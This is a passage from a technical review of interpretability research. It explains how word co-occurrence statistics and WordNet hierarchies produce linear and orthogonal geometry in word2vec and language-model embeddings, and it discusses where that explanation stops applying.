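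Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which approximation word2vec settles on when the vectors have too few dimensions to match every pair. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a simplified version of word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, and replaced the training loss with a quadratic approximation. If x is the dot product of the vectors for words i and j, the loss for that pair is, apart from constants,

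P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x).

The first term favours a high dot product for words that occur together, and the second favours a low one for words paired at random. Setting the derivative to zero gives the dot product at which they balance:

M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j).

These numbers form the normalised co-occurrence matrix M. A pair of words that occurs together as often as chance predicts has an entry of 0. A pair that occurs together ten times as often as chance predicts has an entry of 2 × 9/11 ≈ 1.64 and a PMI of 2.3. The entries of M lie between −2 and 2, while the PMI of two words that never appear together is minus infinity.

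Completing the square turns the loss for each pair into a weight times (x − M_ij)². If all the weights are equal, training fits the table of dot products between vectors to M by least squares. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best solution in d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's k-th coordinate is its entry in the k-th eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue.

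Equal weights are an approximation, but word2vec's weights are close to equal because it also reduces the weight of frequent words. On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, ordinary word2vec reached 68.0% accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions, and vectors computed directly from M reached 66.3%. The same computation on the PMI matrix reached only 8.4%, because rare pairs with extremely negative values dominate the least-squares fit.

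The simplified model also learns the eigenvectors roughly one at a time, starting with those that have the largest eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, the first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the closest words no longer had a recognisable theme.

### Parallelograms, circles and maps

Earlier work used this approach to explain several shapes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" and "female", that affect co-occurrence independently. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute, so each word's vector is a constant plus one vector per attribute. "King" and "queen" differ in the same attribute as "man" and "woman", so the four words form a parallelogram. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues replaced the attributes with continuous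 quantities. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the leading eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine over the year, which place the months on a circle. For places, the eigenvectors are slow waves across the map, from which a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude. The circle remained when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence between two months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. Both papers left hierarchies as an open problem.

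### Co-occurrence along the WordNet tree

Nava and Wyart assume that, apart from random fluctuations, M_ij depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet's tree. "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower", because the last path goes up through "animal" and "organism" and then down through "plant". They also assume that the entries are positive and shrink as the distance grows.

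They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The average entry at distance d was approximately

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d),

which falls to 29% of its value with each step. In terms of raw rates, this corresponds to a word and its parent appearing together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. At two steps the ratio is about 1.2, and at three it is 1.05.

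Nava and Wyart grouped pairs by the depth of their lowest shared ancestor and found that co-occurrence fell with distance within each group. The effect of distance therefore isn't only due to close pairs tending to share a more specific ancestor. These results are averages over many pairs, and individual pairs can depart from the curve.

### Depth modes and branch modes

Suppose every word above the bottom level of the tree has exactly two children. We can then swap "bird" and "fish", along with everything below them, without changing the set of distances in the tree. Symmetries like this largely determine the eigenvectors of M.

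The two kinds of pattern that matter are depth patterns and branch patterns. A depth pattern has the same value for all words at the same depth. A branch pattern belongs to one branching point, such as "animal". It has opposite values on the two sides of the branch and is zero for every other word, including the branching point itself. Within each side, words at the same depth have the same value.

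The first theorem states that the eigenvectors can always be chosen so that each is either a depth pattern or a branch pattern for a single branching point. We call these depth modes and branch modes; Nava and Wyart call them scaling and wavelet modes. The theorem holds because multiplying by M preserves each kind of pattern. When a branch pattern for "animal" is multiplied by M, the result is zero at any word outside the branch, because that word is equally far from matching words on the bird and fish sides and their contributions cancel. Inside the branch, the result again has opposite values on the two sides, so it is another branch pattern for "animal". Depth patterns similarly become depth patterns, so each family can be solved separately.

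The second theorem orders the modes by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth mode with the same sign for every word. The leading mode of each branching point has one sign throughout one side and the opposite sign throughout the other. Its eigenvalue is at least as large as that of the leading mode of any branching point lower in the tree, because the matrix for a tall branch contains the matrix for a shorter branch in its corner, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue.

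As a result, the leading components of the word vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later. The same holds for trees in which every word has three children, or any other fixed number.

### A tree with seven words

Suppose "organism" has the children "animal" and "plant", "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish", and "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the entries of M be 2^(−distance), so they halve with each step. The row for "bird" then contains 1 for itself, 1/2 for "animal", 1/4 for "organism" and "fish", 1/8 for "plant", and 1/16 for "flower" and "tree".

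Now try the pattern that gives 1 to "animal", "bird" and "fish", −1 to the three plant words and 0 to "organism". Multiplying the row for "bird" by this pattern gives

1/2 + 1 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1.5.

The row for "animal" also gives 1.5, the plant rows give −1.5, and the row for "organism" gives 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. The table lists all seven eigenvectors, each scaled to have convenient entries.

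| Eigenvalue | Organism | Animal | Plant | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.66 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 1 | −1.09 | −1.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

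The first, fifth and seventh rows are depth modes. The second row separates animals from plants, and the third and fourth separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The sixth is a second, weaker mode for the animal–plant branching point.

If we keep four dimensions, the word vectors are approximately

- organism: (0.75, 0, 0, 0)
- animal: (0.73, 0.50, 0, 0)
- bird: (0.51, 0.50, 0.61, 0)
- fish: (0.51, 0.50, −0.61, 0)
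- flower: (0.51, −0.50, 0, 0.61)

with "plant" and "tree" as mirror images. A linear probe has no difficulty here. The second coordinate is positive for animal words, negative for plant words and zero for "organism", and a threshold on the third coordinate isolates "bird".

Because the bird–fish and flower–tree patterns share the eigenvalue 0.75, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue, and only the plane they span is well defined. In real data, small fluctuations select an arbitrary pair of directions in that plane. With the steeper decay measured on Wikipedia, the same seven-word tree has eigenvalues of about 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The two fine splits (1.80) are then so close to a depth mode (1.73) that even modest noise would blend all three. The split between animals and plants is less vulnerable to noise because its eigenvalue is well separated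 from the rest.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma-2B

To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart built a tree of nouns from WordNet. They chose nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and assigned each to one WordNet meaning, which left 11,735 words. WordNet allows a concept to have several parents, so they kept only the parent on the longest path to the root. They then removed concepts without a suitable word and connected each of the rest to its nearest remaining ancestor.

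From this tree they sampled regular subtrees with three levels of branching, each containing 15 words. Only 21 words could serve as the root of such a subtree, and they used up to 5,000 subtrees per root. For each subtree, they compared the eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the actual word vectors. They did this for two sets of word vectors, one from the 2,048 leading eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix and the other consisting of Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

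Since individual eigenvectors can mix, they compared whole subspaces. If the columns of V_k are the first k predicted eigenvectors and the columns of U_k are the first k observed ones, the alignment is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random subspace. If one of two predicted directions lies inside the observed plane and the other is perpendicular to it, g(2) is 1/2. Adding up g(k) − k/15 over all k gives a summary score, which is 0 on average for random subspaces and 7 for a perfect match.

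One baseline assigned each word the vector of a random word from the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled vectors only among the 15 words of a subtree, which is a stricter control because it keeps everything those words have in common. A nearly constant depth mode would survive this shuffle, so beating the second baseline requires the words to be on the correct branches.

Nava and Wyart found that the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors both aligned with the predictions better than either baseline. This held when they replaced the exponential curve with a power law, f(d) = 1.967 · (1 + d)^(−2.153). With smaller subtrees of seven words, the number of usable roots rose from 21 to 144, and alignment still exceeded the stricter baseline for most roots.

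The word2vec-style vectors come directly from M, so their agreement shows that the tree summarizes the counts well, but it doesn't test the link between counts and training. The analogy scores are better evidence for that link. Gemma's vectors come from training a language model on next-token prediction, which doesn't force them to match the Wikipedia counts. The theory also has little freedom to fit Gemma's vectors, because its predicted eigenvectors depend only on the decay rate. The other fitted number, 1.967, just multiplies all the eigenvalues.

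Subtrees with the same root share many words, so 5,000 of them provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would.

### Right angles from co-occurrence

The theorems concern eigenvectors, whereas Park and colleagues measured the angle between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child. We can easily connect the two in the seven-word tree if we keep all seven dimensions, so that the dot product of two words' vectors equals their entry in M.

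The vector for a single word is not orthogonal to the step from that word to a more specific one. The dot product of "animal" with the step from "animal" to "bird" is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and the cosine is −0.5. But Park and colleagues' vector for a category is close to an average over all its words. If the animal category is the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", its squared length is 0.611 and its dot product with "bird" is 0.583. The cosine between the category and its step to "bird" is then only −0.05. The cosine between the organism category and its step to the animal category is −0.03. If "bird" is assigned to the wrong parent, the plant category, the cosine is −0.56.

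The angle is nearly right because the category's vector is an average, which makes its dot products with the steps to its three words sum to zero. "Bird" and "fish" occupy equivalent places in the tree, so their dot products are equal, at −0.028 each, and the one for "animal" is +0.056. In a category with hundreds of words, one general word has little weight, so the steps to equivalent subcategories are even closer to perpendicular to the category's vector.

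The symmetry of the tree therefore replaces Park and colleagues' semantic requirement that no kind of animal be more of an animal than another. The argument is only approximate for real categories, which differ in size and shape.

As with random words, the angle in the small example could come partly from the parent's average including the child. Nava and Wyart avoided this by repeating Park and colleagues' full procedure, with separate samples of words for parent and child. They applied it to Gemma's vectors and to vectors computed from the fitted curve. In both cases, the cosines were close to but not exactly 0 for real parents and children, and far from 0 for random parents. Shuffling the word vectors also moved the results away from 0. The co-occurrence vectors also passed the test on held-out words, which scored higher on their category's vector than random words did. Results for the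 co-occurrence vectors varied more than Gemma's.

This experiment derived its vectors from the smooth curve, not from the raw counts, which fluctuate around it. Its only inputs were WordNet's tree and two fitted numbers. It therefore shows that a steady decline in co-occurrence with distance is enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't measure how closely vectors trained on real text follow that pattern.

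### Whether function or statistics explains the geometry

Park and colleagues explain the right angles by starting from what adding a category's vector should do to the output. Nava and Wyart instead explain them by the statistics of text, in which related words occur together. Any method that compresses this co-occurrence into vectors will produce nearly the same arrangement, even if it never generates text.

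The derivation from function is still valid if its premises hold, but we can no longer infer a mechanism for handling hierarchies from right angles in Gemma. If a curve with two parameters produces similar angles, they are weak evidence for such a mechanism. Unlike the functional account, the statistical one also predicts that the same geometry should appear in word2vec and that broad distinctions should take up the leading components.

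The two accounts also differ on words outside a category. The table compares the functional ideal for scores on the "animal" vector with the scores in the seven-word tree, where the vector is the average of the three animal words.

| Word | Functional ideal | Entries halve with each step | Decay fitted to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, fish | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Organism | 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
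| Flower, tree | 0 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

"Bird" and "fish" score equally against the "animal" vector, so adding that vector leaves the odds between them unchanged, as the functional account requires. But it also makes "organism" more likely relative to "flower", which should not happen in the ideal case. One could separate the two accounts by checking whether general words such as "organism" consistently score higher than unrelated words in Gemma. The statistical account also explains why Park and colleagues found similar vectors for neighbouring categories, since "bird" has a dot product of 1/4 with "fish" and only 1/16 with "flower".

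Steering experiments suggest that the functional ideal fails for at least some other concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Moving a word's representation along one axis also shifted the model's rating of the word on other axes, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Making "piano" more beautiful, for instance, should also make it softer. The angles between the axes closely tracked the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. The axes connect opposites, not hierarchical categories, so the finding doesn't count directly against the right angles. But it shows that the directions researchers find for concepts can reflect the associations of ordinary language, even where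 the concepts could vary independently.

The point in training at which categories appear also fits the statistical account. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) trained linear probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the unembedding vectors of Pythia models saved at different points in training. Tested on words they had not seen, the probes began to succeed in a narrow window between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. We would expect this if the output vectors first encode simple statistics such as co-occurrence, but it is also compatible with the model having a functional need for categories early in training.

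Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their results don't rule out function as the driver, because they show only that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry, not that it does so in Gemma. Co-occurrence also isn't clearly separate from function in a language model, since knowing which words appear in similar surroundings helps a model predict the next token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the matrix argument from word2vec to a simplified form of next-token prediction and finds that concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics. A stronger test would be to train language models on texts altered so that co-occurrence no longer follows the WordNet tree. If the right angles remained, something other than co-occurrence would have to produce them.

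### What the derivation leaves out

The theory gives each word a single place in the tree, but a word such as "bank" has several meanings, and its co-occurrence counts combine the counts for all of them. Nava and Wyart avoided this problem by choosing words with one assigned meaning. A language model has to distinguish the meanings using context, which a table of word pairs cannot represent.

The theorems are exact only for regular trees, in which all words at the same depth have the same number of children, and WordNet is irregular. If "animal" had hundreds of descendants and "plant" only a few, swapping the two branches would change the distances, and the separation into depth modes and branch modes would fail. The sampled subtrees are regular by construction, so the alignment scores are weak evidence of how well the theory describes the full hierarchy.

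The measured matrix M also has some negative eigenvalues, which no set of ordinary vectors can reproduce. Nava and Wyart discarded them and checked that the entries of the remaining matrix still declined with distance in the tree.

It is also unclear why the right angles in Gemma-2B depend on whitening. The co-occurrence vectors show the pattern without whitening, and Nava and Wyart found that Gemma's unwhitened vectors still align with the predicted eigenvectors. A few strong directions unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency, may distort angles in the raw vectors without changing the order of the main splits.

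The theory describes one fixed vector per word. In language models, it succeeds mainly with the unembedding vectors, which are the closest counterpart to word2vec's vectors. The alignment was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model.

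## Where co-occurrence derivations stop applying

Co-occurrence counts depend only on the text, but a network's activation vectors also depend on its design, its training, and the input it is processing. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory covers neither the training of transformers nor words whose meaning depends on context. The theory also makes almost no prediction for the small GRUs that repeat random sequences, which shows how little the counts can determine.

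### What the counts predict for the repeat task

Each token in the repeat task is drawn at random from 30 symbols, so no token makes any other more or less likely. Csordás and colleagues did not compare their networks with a co-occurrence theory, so this comparison is inferred from their published results.

If we compute the normalised co-occurrence matrix M from the input sequences alone, every pair of tokens, including two copies of the same token, appears together as often as expected by chance. All the entries of M are therefore 0, apart from sampling noise, and the theory gives the tokens no geometry.

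Each training example contains a sequence of one to nine tokens, with each length equally likely, and its repetition. If we count co-occurrences over whole examples, 3 in every 35 pairs of positions across all examples match a token with its own copy. A token then co-occurs with itself about 3.5 times as often as chance predicts, and with any other token about 0.91 times as often. The entries of M are 1.11 on the diagonal and −0.09 everywhere else.

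This matrix has 29 equal positive eigenvalues and one negative eigenvalue, which we have to discard. The 30 token vectors therefore form a regular simplex in 29 dimensions, with an angle of about 92 degrees between every pair. The equal spacing follows from symmetry, because renaming the tokens doesn't change how the data are generated, so every pair of different tokens has the same expected co-occurrence count. Finding equally spaced token vectors in a trained GRU would not be evidence for the co-occurrence theory, since any theory that treats the tokens alike predicts them.

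M also leaves out position, with a row for the token b but none for "the third token is b". We could give each of the 270 combinations of token and position its own row. Two different tokens never occupy the same position in one sequence, so the entry for such a pair would be −2, the lowest possible value. If we count each feature as co-occurring with itself, nearly all the eigenvectors are contrasts between tokens at a single position, and the few others record sequence length. The theory would then predict a separate 29-dimensional subspace for each position, or 261 dimensions in total. This resembles what the widest GRUs learned, but not the onion representation, in which all positions share the same directions.

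### Different codes from the same sequences

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with and without autoregressive feedback on the same task. The table shows how often swapping one subspace per token succeeded in each group.

| Width | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

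The contrast is sharpest at width 128, where both groups solve the task but the swap works every time without feedback and almost never with it. At width 64, whether a network learns an onion representation or linear subspaces depends on feedback. Counts from the training sequences are the same for both groups, so they cannot predict which code a network will learn.

During the output phase, one group reads the repeated sequence and the other reads blanks. If we count only what each network reads, the theory predicts a simplex for the first group and no geometry for the second. Neither prediction includes position, so this difference in input doesn't account for the groups' different codes for position. The learned codes also differ between networks that read the same kind of input. With feedback, networks of width 64 learned an onion, while networks of width 1,024 learned a subspace for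 each position.

In the co-occurrence theory, width sets how many of the leading eigenvectors of M the vectors use, so narrow vectors are wide vectors with the last coordinates removed. Removing coordinates from a set of separate subspaces would delete some tokens or positions, whereas the onion representation keeps all nine positions and distinguishes them by magnitude.

Random sequences are an extreme case. Ordinary text has strong associations between words, which could constrain a network's representations much more. The GRUs show only that pair counts don't always determine the geometry.

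### Why the formal results cover only the final layer

The polytope theory and the earlier proof about concepts with two opposite values both depend on the fact that adding a vector to a language model's final activations changes the log odds between two tokens by the same amount in every text.

At an earlier layer, the activation vector h must still pass through the remaining layers, which compute a function F. Adding a small vector v to h changes the final activation vector by approximately J(h)v, where J(h), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of F at h. This matrix generally depends on h, so the same v can make animal words more likely in one text and less likely in another. The step in the proofs that gives each concept a fixed vector therefore no longer works.

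For this reason, Lee and colleagues object to citing these proofs to support linear methods in middle layers. In the experiments they review, probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle of a network and get worse towards the end. For a group of behaviours including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, the best layer in a 28-layer model was the 15th. Researchers who found nonlinear representations most often found them in the last layer, where the theory favours linear ones. According to the survey, Skean and colleagues explained in 2025 why middle layers often give better representations, but not why those representations are linear.

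Middle layers may still have linear structure. The Jacobian may be nearly constant over the inputs that matter for a particular concept, but that has to be measured.

### How often a pair must appear in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for facts such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. They call a relation linear if one matrix W and one vector b work for all its subjects:

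o ≈ Ws + b.

For the instrument relation, s is the middle-layer activation vector for "Miles Davis", and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers estimated W by averaging the Jacobian over eight examples, which works only if the Jacobian is similar across subjects. They then used the map to edit a subject's vector, for instance to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of successful edits measures how linear the relation is.

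"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" tested about two dozen relations in three open models and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average for relations whose pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (6B) and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

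In the OLMo models, edit success correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with subject frequency (0.66) or object frequency (0.59). The researchers also examined eight saved versions of the models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. A relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to be linear even in the earliest version, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training.

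This use of co-occurrence differs from the one in the eigenvector theory. M contains ratios, so adding ten times as much of the same kind of text leaves it unchanged, whereas the threshold concerns raw counts, which grow with every additional document. Merullo and colleagues' result therefore helps predict when a network has learned a linear map, but not what shape its representations will have. The threshold also varied between models. The smaller OLMo needed about four times as many examples as the larger one, which suggests that size matters too, although the researchers caution against drawing conclusions from three models.

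A model can also recall a fact without a linear map. Given five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits made with a linear map succeeded for only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls them, and mention the nonlinear codes in small GRUs as a reason to look for other mechanisms. The failed map shows only that no single map of this kind works well for all stars, so constellations may still have directions of their own.

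The evidence is also correlational. Countries and stars differ in many ways besides how often they appear in text, and the researchers did not add or remove documents to see whether linearity changed. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues still list as open questions whether co-occurrence causes linear representations and whether other factors contribute.

### Hierarchies in the hidden layers

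The child-to-parent maps that Sakata and colleagues fitted in April 2026 are of the same kind. They fitted a separate map for each step of a hierarchy, such as "Osaka" to "Japan" or "Japan" to "Eastern Asia", using eight examples per map. In Llama 3.1 8B, each map led from the child's vector at layer 12 to the parent's at layer 21 of 32, well before the final layer, which the formal results cover.

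The category vectors obtained by running the maps backwards did better than an ordinary linear classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was 13 to 26 percentage points less accurate, depending on the domain, even though it had seen some of the test data during training. Interventions with its vectors succeeded 9 to 33 points less often. For the maps, accuracy and intervention success both peaked when the reversed map was limited to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the models' activation vectors.

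Sakata and colleagues then fitted a map on one domain, such as places, and tested it on another, such as people. The map often still identified the right parents, but interventions became much less effective, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. A linear readout can therefore work in a new domain even when the later layers use different directions there.

The hierarchies nevertheless had similar shapes. The researchers compared the sets of category vectors with a method that links points at increasing distances and tracks which clusters and loops form. The average difference between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. But only the hierarchies' vectors had gone through a fitted map, so the map may account for part of the gap.

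A co-occurrence theory would roughly predict similar shapes, since the tree theorems apply to any regular hierarchy in which co-occurrence falls with distance. But the theory does not determine which directions the later layers use, and the models differed in this. The table compares the four models on organisms, using only examples that all of them classified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

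| Model | Right parent identified | Answer changed by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

The categories are equally readable in the two Qwen3 models' representations, but the interventions work much less often in the larger model. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. Alternatively, the chosen layers or edit strength may suit that model poorly. Success also depends on the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, interventions on places succeeded 62% of the time with a multiple-choice prompt and 83% with simple sentences such as "Osaka is part of Japan".

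### What a context adds

Some features depend on the particular text the model is reading, so a table of word co-occurrences can't contain them. One example is the number of characters since the last line break, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve.

The sense of an ambiguous word is a less obvious case, because the counts do contain some information about it. Suppose 5% of the uses of "may" refer to the month. If the month co-occurs with "June" ten times as often as chance predicts, and the verb co-occurs with "June" at the chance rate, the combined ratio is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. The entry in M is then 0.37, compared with 1.64 for the month alone. A single vector for "may" would be only weakly associated with the other months.

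Karkada and colleagues left May out when they plotted a circle of months from word vectors. In a language model, they found that the arrangement of months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Co-occurrence counts can explain the circle, but not how the model uses context to move "May" onto it, which Karkada and colleagues leave to a future theory.

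If activation vectors were simple sums, a given context might add the same vector to every word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in hidden layers in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others with instructions to think about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The shift caused by a context is the word's vector in that prompt minus its vector in the neutral prompt.

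In four models that Hu and colleagues examined closely, a word's shift typically differed from the average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees, depending on the model and layer. They correctly conclude that no single vector fully captures the effect of a context, but a shared vector captures much of it. Unrelated shifts in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular to their average, whereas at the angles observed, the common direction accounts for roughly half of a shift's squared length.

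The rest has some structure. Shifts for concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those for abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less. The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted a word's shift in one model from a weighted average of other words' shifts in that model, with more weight on words whose shifts resembled its own in a different model. These predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights.

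Hu and colleagues also compared how different models arrange about 300 words relative to one another. The arrangements in two language models were much more similar to each other than to those in word2vec or GloVe, and assigning words to prompts at random reduced the similarity. They infer that co-occurrence cannot account for the shared arrangement. But the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that word2vec and GloVe, which summarize pair counts, do not fully account for it. Language models can also learn from patterns involving three or more words, which are just as much a property of the text.

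The 23 models in the study differ in design, size and training text, so we can't tell from their agreement which of these matters most. Six are Pythia models with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Comparing how contexts shift words in those six would isolate the effect of size, much as the GRU experiments did for width.
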